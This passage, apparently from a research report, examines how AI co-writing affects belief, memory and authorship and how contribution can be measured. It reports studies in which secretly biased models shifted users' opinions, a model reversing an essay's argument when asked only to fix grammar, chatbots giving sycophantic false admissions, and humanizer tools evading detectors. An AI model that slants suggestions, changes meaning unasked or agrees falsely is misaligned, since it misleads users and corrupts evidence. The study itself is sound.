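An extended version adds the reason for using AI, who controlled the process, and whether anyone could reconstruct it later. Authors can apply the code to a whole document or to a single paragraph. The core facets would describe the four versions of the apology letter roughly like this:

| Variant | Form | Generation | Evaluation |
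|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated | F2, corrected grammar | G0, written by a person | E3, full review, if the owner reread it |
| Edited | F3, local changes of style | G2, simple prompt | E3, full review |
| Skimmed | F0, no change | G2, simple prompt | E2, partial review at most |
| Never read | F0, no change | G2, simple prompt | E0, no review |

The code distinguishes all four letters, which a yes-or-no label would treat alike. It even separates the skimmed letter from the unread one, which a chat log can't do. But it relies on the owner's own report, and an owner facing a lawsuit has a reason to choose the more convenient number. The Form facet also doesn't show who made the changes. F2 in the first row means the model corrected the owner's sentences, while F3 in the second means the owner rewrote the model's.

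Xexéo applies the code to his own article, which he developed in a long conversation with a model, and his annotations show how hard it is to annotate honestly. He rates the article's evaluation as E3, which he defines as a person having reviewed the entire text, but he explains that he reviewed its "conceptual structure and main claims", which sounds more like E2. He also rates its traceability as T2 in one place and T3 in another. He acknowledges that more facets can cause fatigue and false precision, and says that researchers still need to test whether different people would assign the same codes.

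People may also misjudge the AI's part without meaning to. In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues analysed 125 interviews in which creative professionals described their work with AI. They sorted recurring phrases by whether they presented a person or AI as the one acting, then calculated the AI's share. The AI's share was high when people described their process and lower when they said who made the creative decisions. Some who had apparently handed over much of the work to AI said they were fully in charge.

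Vintar and colleagues call this self-deception, but part of the difference may come from their method. They counted "I use AI" as a phrase about the AI's activity, and the walkthrough question asked how AI fitted into the person's process, so such phrases were bound to appear. A film director can also truthfully claim to make the decisions while other people operate the cameras. After human experts also rated the interviews, the researchers concluded that people often underestimate the AI's contribution, but that its share is sometimes truly unclear. An author's disclosure is therefore better evidence when it describes particular actions, such as which paragraphs came from a prompt, than when it describes who was in control. Someone with the chat log and the drafts can check whether those actions happened.

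## Experiments on what co-writing does to belief, memory and ownership

An honest author can still give a wrong account of how a text came about. They may have forgotten which ideas were the model's, or its suggestions may have changed their mind while they wrote. Experimenters can study both problems because they can record what the model suggested and compare people who saw its suggestions with people who did not.

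### Opinions that shift during writing

The best-known early experiment is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

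People who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. Critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without using any suggested text, so they did not simply accept whatever appeared. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had seen favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the model, only 30 percent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

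Participants' opinions shifted more in their posts than in their survey answers. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, was about 0.5 for the posts and about 0.2 for the survey answers. Some participants therefore probably wrote things they did not quite believe, so a post from these sessions may overstate how far its writer agreed with the model.

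The main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because they feared people would then stick to their answers. So they could compare the groups but not identify who had changed their mind. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published later experiments on more divisive topics. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Their attitudes moved towards the position that the researchers had again secretly biased the model to favour. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text, and that warnings before or after the task made no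 difference.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers suggest this is because people in effect write the biased view themselves, and writing something can change what one thinks. This explanation fits less well for people who used none of the suggested text, who may just have read an argument they had not considered. An investigator who looks only for copied words would miss that kind of influence. Both teams biased their models on purpose, so their results show how a slanted assistant can influence people, but not how much an ordinary one does.

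These shifts matter because we usually read a text as evidence of what its writer already thought. Suppose the shop owner is unsure why parts keep arriving broken and asks a chatbot to help write a warning to the packer. The drafts repeatedly describe the packer as careless, and by the end the owner believes it. The letter is sincere, but it expresses a belief that the model helped to produce. It would be poor evidence that the owner blamed the packer when cutting the packer's hours a week earlier. Messages from before the session would be much better evidence, as they were in the Krafton case.

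The survey figures also suggest how often a model changes someone's answer. If the favourable suggestions pushed nobody the other way, then out of every 45 people who ended up agreeing with the model, 35 would have agreed anyway, and the suggestions changed the answers of the other 10, or about 22 percent. A defendant who says that a chatbot changed their mind could be telling the truth, but needs better evidence than having used one.

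### Edits that change the meaning

A model can also misstate a writer's opinion without changing what the writer believes. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 adults in Britain rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. One of three models then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved.

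These readers judged the same writers to be more extreme in the AI-assisted paragraphs, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had seen only the writer's numerical rating, and still about 5 or 6 points when it had the writer's whole paragraph and was only supposed to rewrite or improve it.

Writers edited the model's paragraph in only 23 percent of cases and preferred it to their own in 63 percent. Yet most of them disliked the idea of AI making their views seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a warning that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the text. Approving a draft is therefore good evidence that a person accepts its general position, but weak evidence that they hold it as strongly as the wording suggests.

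Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, which assumes that people's own paragraphs represent them accurately. But some people write less confidently than they feel, and the model may have corrected a false impression of them. The model added 18.3 points of apparent confidence for writers who had seemed unsure in their own paragraphs, and only 2.6 for those who had already seemed confident. In about half of the cases where writers preferred the model's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

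Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. About half of the 55 had it generate much of their essay. Among those participants, the share of essays that another model judged neutral was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than in the control group. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no firm view may have been the most willing to rely on it.

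The two results probably differ because the prompts differed. The British writers had given the model their position, and it argued for it more forcefully than they had. Someone who gives a model only the question is likely to get an answer that covers both sides. Investigators can therefore expect a draft to overstate the writer's view if the prompt included it, and to make that view less clear if the prompt left it out.

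Abdulhai and colleagues also gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*, and dropped the "perhaps". The models were also given an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some substantive changes but could hardly explain this reversal. Such an error could matter a great deal in the dictated version of the shop's letter, where the owner asks only for better grammar and has the least reason to check the meaning.

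### Feeling like the author

People often put their name to generated text that they do not feel is theirs. Draxler, Werner and colleagues showed this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), through two studies in which 30 and 96 participants wrote postcards with GPT-3. Participants generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the generated text, but they did not publicly name the AI as its author. Fitting the model to their own style did not remove this effect. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

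In the second study, some participants believed that a human ghostwriter had helped them. They were more willing to regard the ghostwriter as the text's owner than the AI, but still often left the ghostwriter out of the byline. People may therefore fail to credit an AI more from an old habit of not crediting helpers than from any special attitude towards machines. The main weakness is that participants wrote postcards, and hardly anyone expects a postcard to say who helped write it. Draxler and colleagues also ran both studies before journals had rules on crediting AI. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a byline as evidence that the person named feels they wrote the text.

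A person's feeling of authorship may also be a poor guide to how much they contributed. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 302 people who had half an hour to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. The researchers also measured how much of the model's wording and ideas ended up in the essay.

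Confidence fell by at least two points on a seven-point scale for 83 people. They felt less like the author than the 171 people whose confidence stayed stable, and their essays contained more of the model's material. Another 33 people lost confidence and then recovered it. They also felt less ownership than the stable group, although their essays did not contain significantly more of the model's material. The researchers could have missed a real difference in a group this small. Temporary self-doubt may also make people feel less like authors without changing what they contribute.

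The study cannot show why confidence and contribution fell together. People whose confidence declined asked the model for direct edits more often than people whose confidence stayed stable, and those whose confidence recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose confidence did not. Asking for edits may lower a writer's confidence, or a writer who is losing confidence may ask for more edits. Also, 19 percent of participants said the repeated ratings distracted them or made them think more about their choices.

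People may mean different things when they call a text their own. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used an AI tool to answer posts from online mental health communities. How much they felt a reply was theirs depended partly on whether it expressed what they had wanted to say and whether they had decided what to keep. Someone who tells a court "I wrote that" may therefore mean "I decided to say that", so a lawyer would learn more by asking who typed the sentence and what the prompt was.

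Willingness to take responsibility seems to vary less with the AI's contribution than the feeling of ownership does. *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) reports a 30-person experiment on programming with AI. According to Camargo's summary in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026), participants felt that code was less theirs, and attributed more of it to the AI, when the AI had contributed more. But they remained about as willing to be accountable for code in live systems. This appears to conflict with the findings cited in *Rewriting the Self* that people feel less accountable when an AI-written message fails. Timing may explain the difference, because it is easier to accept responsibility for a program before it fails. Camargo notes that the programming studies provide no evidence about how people behave after a failure.

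### Remembering who wrote what

Questions about who wrote a passage often come up long after it was written. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can answer them a week later. The 184 participants, in Britain and the United States, came up with solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and wrote a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, in all four combinations. When they used it for an idea, they had to paste the idea in from the chat.

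About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they recognised, they said whether they had thought of the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Guessing would have been right half the time.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
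| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People remembered fairly well who had written a sentence. They were much worse at remembering who had come up with an idea, especially when they had put the AI's idea into their own words, in which case they claimed it as their own 62 percent of the time.

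We can use these figures to estimate how much a witness's answer is worth. Suppose a witness wrote a sentence without AI, and that before hearing from them we think it equally likely that the idea was theirs or the model's. If they say that the idea was theirs, the probability that they are right is

0.924 / (0.924 + 0.623) ≈ 60 percent

If they say that it came from the model, the probability is

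0.377 / (0.377 + 0.076) ≈ 83 percent

So an admission that the AI supplied an idea is much better evidence than a denial, even if the witness is completely honest. The witness's confidence would not help either, because when participants had written up an AI's idea themselves, their confidence averaged about 80 out of 100 and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

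Zindulka and colleagues showed participants the sentences again but not the original ideas, which probably made the questions about ideas harder. Participants also had no access to their chats. In a dispute, a lawyer could show a witness the chat log, and the witness might then really remember or might simply repeat what is in it. It would be better to ask what the witness remembers before showing the log.

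The results give some support to a witness who misremembers whether AI helped with a particular paragraph. They give much less to someone who denies having used AI at all, as the trainee barrister in *Ayinde* did, because participants had to remember which ideas and sentences the chatbot had helped with, not whether they had ever used it. Some witnesses could also honestly but wrongly sign the declaration proposed in England that AI had not "influenced" their evidence, because people remember the origin of ideas worst.

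A police officer who edits an AI draft has to remember whether they saw what it describes, not just whether a sentence came from the model. Seeing something usually leaves more detailed memories than thinking of a way to reduce plastic waste, so officers may do better than the participants did. However, Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-edited images and videos gave people false memories. A court should therefore not assume that seeing the real event protects an officer from false memories.

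### How other people divide credit and blame

Readers who do not know that AI was involved credit the writer for the model's polish. In another of their studies, Röttger and colleagues had 802 readers play a game with real money. In each round, a reader had 20 pence and decided how much to send to a paragraph's author. The researchers tripled that amount, and the author could return some of it. Readers sent an average of 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was largest where the model had most changed how the writer came across.

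People assign responsibility differently when they know an AI is involved. *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) compared successful and unsuccessful conversations in an ordinary messaging app and in one that suggested AI-generated replies. When a conversation went badly, people put some of the responsibility on the AI and less on the other person, but they did not give the AI a similar share when a conversation went well. Madeleine Elish had used "moral crumple zone" for a nearby person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The paper's title applies the phrase to the AI, which received blame that would otherwise have fallen on a person.

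This suggests that telling a jury a chatbot drafted a letter could make the sender look less responsible, even where the law doesn't treat that as an excuse. But the experiment used short suggested replies in a chat, and a juror may be less forgiving of someone who asked for a whole letter and never read it.

Hohenstein and Jung compared conversations with and without AI, while Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues varied the kind of model a person used and found that training it on the person's own writing generally made little difference to blame. This difference in design may explain why the results seem to conflict. People may blame a user less because an AI was involved at all, and not care much how it was trained.

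Suspicion may also fall on people who did not use AI. Several people Kim and colleagues interviewed expected that once AI help became common in mental health forums, members would start to doubt replies that someone had written alone. This is a prediction by people trying out a prototype, but it is plausible, and the same doubt could affect offenders' apologies as much as forum posts.

### Confessions, contracts and testimony

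Most of these experiments paid strangers to write for at most an hour or two about something that would not affect their lives. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people may check AI text more carefully when more depends on it. Some certainly do, but the lawyers whom courts have fined for citing invented cases had their reputations at stake and still did not read what they signed. So high stakes alone are not a good reason to assume that someone read a draft.

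Participants in the memory experiment gained nothing by claiming an idea, so their wrong answers were mostly honest mistakes. In a real dispute, a witness who would benefit from claiming an idea, or from blaming it on the model, may also lie. The 60 percent figure would then be too high.

A confession, unlike an essay about social media, describes what the writer did. People usually remember what they did, and those memories may protect them from a model's suggestions better than a loosely held opinion does. None of these experiments tested whether people came to believe they had done something after a model added it to their account of their own behaviour. The experiments are therefore weak support for a defendant who says that a chatbot talked them into a false confession, but they do not rule it out.

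In contracts, edits that change meaning are more worrying than any shift in belief. If a supplier types "we aim to deliver by Friday" and the model returns "we will deliver by Friday", the supplier may be bound by a promise they never meant to make. The experiments had no other party who could question or rely on the new wording, so they don't show how often such a change would survive a negotiation.

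Short tasks also can't show how people adapt to writing with AI over months. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience of its lead author, who has a speech impairment and communicates by typing. He recorded his messages for seven months, trained a model on them, and then used its suggestions every day for three months. While recording, he began to avoid swearing and certain jokes because he knew the app was saving his words. He later removed other expressions that he didn't want the model to produce on its own, so the messages it learned from were politer than his usual ones. One person's experience can't show how common such self-censorship is, but a long chat log may leave out things that its writer would say elsewhere.

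## Methods for measuring who contributed what

People remember poorly where their ideas came from, so researchers have looked for ways to measure contributions without asking them. Some methods infer from the finished text how it was probably written. Others use records that software keeps during writing. These records are usually better evidence, but someone has to have kept them before the dispute began, and a customer who receives a letter of apology from a shop, for example, can examine only the letter.

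### How much of the text the prompt explains

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a formula that needs both the prompt and the output. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each successive word. A text's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so a text with one chance in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. If *x* is what the user supplied and *y* is the output, then

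I(*y*) = −log₂ p(*y*)

I(*y* | *x*) = −log₂ p(*y* | *x*)

I(*x*; *y*) = I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)

I(*y*) is the model's surprisal for the output without the prompt, and I(*y* | *x*) is its surprisal with the prompt. The difference, I(*x*; *y*), is the part that the prompt explains, and the human contribution is that part divided by the total, I(*x*; *y*) / I(*y*). If a letter has 200 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 120 bits with it, the prompt explains 80 bits, so the human contribution is 80/200, or 40 percent. The other 120 bits come from details that the prompt left open and the model filled in.

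To test the formula, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items each from news, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Models wrote new versions from less and less material, first polishing the full text, then working from a summary, then a title and finally, except for poems, only a subject. The measured human share fell at each step, as expected. Human judges compared 1,000 pairs of outputs and agreed with the formula about which had more human input in 97.4 percent of them, but the researchers left out close calls by using only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. In logs of real ChatGPT use, a request to retell a supplied story in the second person scored 92.9 percent, while a request for 50 words on an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16.1 percent.

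The formula counts everything in the prompt as the user's, including a paragraph pasted in from another chatbot. It doesn't account for what the user does with the output afterwards, and Xie and colleagues warn that such editing and selection may matter for copyright. The score also falls if the user asks for a longer version of the same idea, and it can stay high when the model changes the meaning. When Claude Haiku reversed the conclusion of the student essay, nearly every word of the result was already in the prompt, so the student would get almost all the credit for an argument they had not made.

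When only the output is available, Xie and colleagues estimate the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have produced it. They can't estimate the actual contribution, because someone could have pasted the whole text into the model and asked for a copy.

### What a model would have written anyway

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object that this formula compares the user's prompt with no prompt at all. Every user has to say what kind of text they want, so the formula gives them credit for content that any request would have produced. Sharma and colleagues instead use the text a model writes from a bare description of the task as their baseline. They adapted the idea from baseball, where analysts compare a player with a replacement that any team could sign cheaply.

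Their method does not need the prompt. For a news article, with the headline as the task, it works as follows:

1. A model writes its own article from the headline alone.
2. The model breaks both articles into short facts, each with a subject, an action, an object and any figure, date or quotation.
3. From each list of facts, the model writes new articles of the original length. This removes most of the first author's wording.
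4. The model measures how surprising the new articles are to a reader who has only the headline. A statistical test checks whether those based on the original article are more surprising than those based on the model's own.
5. If they are, the model deletes facts from both lists and repeats the third and fourth steps.

The score is the share of facts the model has deleted by the time the difference disappears. The median score was 0.7 for 100 human-written news articles and 0.0 for articles a model wrote from the same headlines. When a model translated the human-written articles into German or Korean and back, the results were still similar to those for the originals, which is an advantage for people who write in one language and publish in another.

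Style still affects the results somewhat. Articles by a different model and articles disguised by a paraphrasing tool scored between the human and the model articles, although no person had added any ideas. The score also depends on the measuring model's store of facts. Sharma and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and fewer facts might count as surprising with a model that covers more of them. They say nobody should use a score as proof of authorship or grounds for punishment, since people have unoriginal ideas too. School essays scored lower than news articles, probably because they contained fewer little-known facts.

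### Detectors and polished prose

Schools and publishers more often use a detector, which scores how likely it is that a model wrote a text and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. The best detectors do very well when one author, human or machine, wrote the whole text. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial detector Pangram 4 caught 97.3 percent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only 0.3 percent of human ones. But when a model had made minor corrections to human essays, Pangram flagged 54.6 percent of them.

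Suppose that in a class of 100 students, 90 write their own essays and have a model correct them, while 10 have a model write the whole essay. At those rates, Pangram would flag about 49 of the first group and all 10 of the second, so only about one in six flagged students would have handed in an essay written by a model. The rates come from different sets of texts, so this is only an illustration, but a detector that very rarely flags prose written without AI can still mislead a teacher whose students use a model to correct their grammar.

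A yes-or-no detector has to label edited text as either AI-written or not, and many detectors respond to polish itself. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers before and after human professionals edited them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Editing raised one detector's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered another's from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. The worst detectors measured little more than how predictable each word was, and academic prose uses many predictable words.

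Several of those 13 are old research methods, and the leading commercial products make fewer such mistakes. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts published in 2013–15. After Gemini 3 Flash refined those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. The researchers had asked for better and more human-sounding prose, so the edits went beyond grammar. A commercial tool for disguising AI text, called a "humanizer", then got more than 96 percent of the AI versions past both detectors. A student who has a model polish an essay can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write it and then disguises the result.

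Researchers have also tried to identify which parts of a text a model wrote. An early attempt, *Automatic Authorship Analysis in Human-AI Collaborative Writing* (Richburg, Bao and Carpuat, 2024), used 1,447 sessions in which people had written with GPT-3. The software had logged whether each segment came from the person, from the model, or from the model with the person's edits. When all the human text and all the model text from a session were pooled, classifiers told them apart with F1 scores of 0.8 or more. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The classifiers did worse on single segments, and worse again when they also had to recognise model text that the person had edited.

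Recent detectors do better at this three-way task. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, report an F1 of 0.916 for sorting whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated. Their detector also estimates, for each word, whether a model changed it and how much. Averaging over the text gives the scope *Q*, which is the share of words affected, and the intensity *M*, which is the average size of those changes. The overall amount of editing is

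*S* = *Q* × *M*

Bao and colleagues report scope (the share of words changed) and intensity (how heavily they were changed) separately, because multiplying the two can give the same result for very different edits. Light changes to 80 percent of the words, with an intensity of 0.1, give 0.08, and so does heavy rewriting of 10 percent of the words, with an intensity of 0.8. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, the detector scores the edited one higher about 88.5 percent of the time. That makes it useful for finding passages to ask about, but too unreliable to settle who chose a single word in a contract.

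The detector also cannot mark a deletion, because deleted words do not appear in the finished text. If a model cuts "I think" from a witness's statement, even a perfect word-level detector would miss the edit.

### Who had the ideas

In August 2026 the AI detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, said that nobody could doubt that the article gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Pangram's result and Gigot's statement could both be correct, because the detector classifies wording and Gigot was talking about what Druckenmiller believed.

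Rajendhran and colleagues built IdeaLens to judge whether a person or a model came up with the ideas in a text. They had a model reduce a million web documents to outlines. Each item in an outline gives a passage's role, such as evaluation, and a short paraphrase of its content. They then trained IdeaLens to predict from the outline alone whether Pangram had labelled the document human or AI. IdeaLens flagged as AI 6.8 percent of texts that models had written from full human outlines, while Pangram flagged 92.4 percent. The researchers also had students and faculty write 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories. IdeaLens flagged 68 percent of the human-written stories, and Pangram flagged 8 percent.

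Sharma and colleagues object that IdeaLens learned from labels about prose, not about ideas. The objection is fair, but when Rajendhran and colleagues trained a second detector on the same labels, using full texts instead of outlines, it behaved much like Pangram, so the outlines do make a difference. IdeaLens still missed about a third of the stories with AI plots. It also rated the ideas in Druckenmiller's op-ed as AI-generated, but Rajendhran and colleagues say this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote it. Even if the prediction is correct, he may have read a model's argument, found it convincing and adopted it as his own.

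### Marks that the model leaves in the text

A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by having its model mark text as it writes. When two words would work equally well, a model normally chooses between them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 14, 2026) explains that for Claude, a secret key and the few preceding words now determine the choice. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words follow it more often than they would by chance. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU's labelling requirement. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including some released before August. Anthropic was offering the detector only to certain organisations, such as regulators, police, news media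 and researchers.

The watermark depends on having several suitable words to choose from, so it is weak in short texts and in factual passages where only one word is right. If Claude corrects only the grammar of a letter, there may be too few changes to detect, though Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that even proofread text can set off the detector. If Claude translates the letter, the whole translation carries the mark even though the ideas are all the writer's. Anthropic says the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. The mark also does not identify the user. A missing mark proves little, because someone may have rewritten the text or used another company's model.

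Some researchers want the watermark to record what kind of help the model gave. In *On the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model first classifies the prompt as a request either to edit supplied text or to create something from a brief idea. Each role has its own randomly chosen half of the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours words from the half that matches its role. Counting the words from each half then indicates which role the model had. In a text of 100 words, about 50 should fall in the editing half by chance. If 70 do, the model was very probably editing, because a count at least that high would occur by chance in only about 1 in 25,000 such texts.

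With Llama-3, the method correctly distinguished editing from creating 98 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the best of five ordinary detectors. With the much older GPT-2, the figures were 80 and 78 percent. Favouring certain words also makes the text a little less natural, which Anthropic's method avoids by changing only how the model chooses between almost equally likely words. *Intent-Aware Controllable Watermarking* (IACW), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another watermark that separates editing from generation. That watermark still identified the AI's role 95 percent of the time after a fifth of the text was lost. The "intent" in the title is the kind of task the user set, so the watermark would not show what the user hoped to achieve.

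These methods work only if the provider cooperates. They also suit a single request better than a long conversation, in which a user may ask for a draft, rewrite half of it and then ask for corrections. Chang and colleagues leave such conversations to future work.

### Records kept during writing

A provenance record shows which words came from whom without relying on style. One kind, the keystroke history, stores each insertion and deletion with its time. If 200 words appear at once, the writer pasted them. Typing with pauses and corrections suggests that the writer was composing, but a person can also type out a model's answer from a second screen and add a few pauses.

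Writing software can also mark what the writer pastes. In the text editor iA Writer, a writer can label pasted text as AI-written. The text then appears in grey and turns black word by word as the writer replaces it. The program stores the labels in a block at the end of the file. Because the program relies on users to mark what they paste, its maker, iA, tells them it is up to them how honest they want to be. Editing the file in another program puts the labels in the wrong places, though iA Writer warns the user when this happens. The record is useful to writers who want to keep track of which words are their own, but in court it would carry little more weight than the writer's testimony.

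A prompt log is harder for the user to alter afterwards if the provider keeps a copy. It also shows what the user asked for, so an investigator can trace ideas as well as wording. Sharma and colleagues describe a method by Eunsu Kim and others that breaks a task's goals into specific requirements and traces each one through the conversation to the person or the model. In the Krafton case, such a record would have shown whether Krafton's CEO or ChatGPT first proposed locking the studio out of Steam.

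Most software does not keep track of ideas in this way. In their November 2026 review of AI systems, Ram and colleagues use six properties to describe how a system treats the user's intent. These are grain (whether the intent specifies a goal or particular steps), gap (what it leaves open), explicitness (how directly the user expresses it), temporal scope (how long the system goes on using it), commitment (how firmly the user holds it) and provenance (who shaped it). In the systems they reviewed, the user and the system often shaped the intent together, because the system offered options and the user picked one. If a chatbot offers the shop owner five reasons for a late delivery and the owner picks the third, the owner did want a letter giving that reason, but would have wanted a different letter if the list had been different.

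Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom track intentions that a person and a system form together. The design tool CoExploreDS is an exception, as it marks which of the two filled in each part. They warn that without a record, people may mistake the system's suggestion for their own idea. This fits the memory experiment in which participants often claimed a chatbot's ideas. Hardly any of the systems distinguished a passing wish from a settled intention. The log of a system that doesn't make this distinction may record "what if we blamed the courier?" in the same way as a firm instruction to do it.

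### Measuring the defective-part sentence

The share formula can also be applied to one sentence by counting only the bits in that sentence, given the letter up to that point. Suppose that "we knew the part was defective when we shipped it" has 40 bits of surprisal without the owner's one-line request and 38 with it. The prompt then explains 2 bits, or 5 percent, and the sentence is almost wholly the model's. If the owner had dictated the letter, the model would only have had to copy the sentence. Its surprisal might fall from 40 bits to 2, which gives the owner 95 percent. These numbers are invented, but the large difference between them is realistic. The other methods would probably give these results:

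| Method | If the owner dictated the sentence | If the owner typed only the one-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the prompt explains | Almost all | Almost none |
| Value Over Language Model | High, because the confession is an unusual detail | Possibly also high, for the same reason |
| Ordinary detector | Uncertain, because the model corrected the grammar | Probably flags a long letter, unreliable for one sentence |
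| Watermark for the model's role | Editing, if the letter is long enough | Creating, if the letter is long enough |
| Keystroke history | The owner typing the sentence | The sentence arriving in a paste |

Value Over Language Model could badly misattribute content here. It treats content as human if a model would rarely produce it from the task alone, but a model that samples its words at random sometimes produces a detail it would rarely produce again. If only one draft in a hundred mentions a defect, that detail will look like something the owner must have supplied, even though anyone with the prompt can see that the owner did not.

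The edited, skimmed and unread letters all belong in the last column, since the owner typed the same request each time. A keystroke history might distinguish the edited letter by showing changes to the greeting and closing. None of the methods can show whether the owner who changed nothing had read the draft.

These measurements also don't show what the owner knew. Suppose the packer had told the owner about the crack on the morning the part went out. The owner types the one-line request, reads the confession the model wrote, knows it is true and sends it. The formula still attributes 95 percent of the sentence to the model, but the owner has knowingly told the customer the truth. Another owner might dictate the same sentence to protect a supplier while believing the part was sound. The formula would attribute 95 percent of the sentence to that owner, who thought it was false. To tell these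 owners apart, the customer's lawyer would learn more from the packer's messages that morning than from a more precise measurement of the letter.

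## What a transcript shows about the model's own beliefs

Suppose the owner, now facing a lawsuit, asks the chatbot, "You made up that line about the defect, didn't you?" The reply is "You're right, and I'm sorry," followed by an admission that the chatbot invented the line. The owner saves it for the trial. The customer's lawyer then pastes the letter into the same chatbot and asks, "You got the defect from something the owner told you, didn't you?" The reply is an equally sincere-looking admission that it did. Each admission repeats what the question suggested, so neither helps to show where the line came from.

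Models produce such admissions partly because of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) defines this as a tendency to give responses that fit the user's actual or apparent beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. It cites a 2025 study in which users stated a wrong opinion, in words as simple as "I believe the answer is X". Models agreed 63.7 percent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across seven model families. Working out how much of this the user caused also requires knowing how often a model gets the answer wrong without any suggestion. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) accounts for this by measuring how often a model first answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer after the user objects.

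Accusing a model of something affects its answer much as stating an opinion does, and can lead it to confess. Role-play, in which the model writes as a character that the prompt sets up, can produce a confession even without an accusation. If someone types "write the diary of a chatbot that secretly hates its users," the diary will probably express hatred. People who see only a screenshot of the diary do not know that the user asked for the hatred.

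### Two apologies on Grok's account

In late December 2025, people on X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. On January 1, 2026, Grok's account posted a letter expressing deep regret for an image of two young girls. The letter called the image "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets reported an apology, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026).

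A user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology note" explaining the episode to people who had not followed it. *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images* quotes this prompt beside another user's request to "issue a defiant non-apology". The second prompt produced a letter in the same format, which dismissed the image as "just pixels" and suggested that anyone who objected should log off. The users chose the tone of each letter, so neither is evidence of Grok's own attitude.

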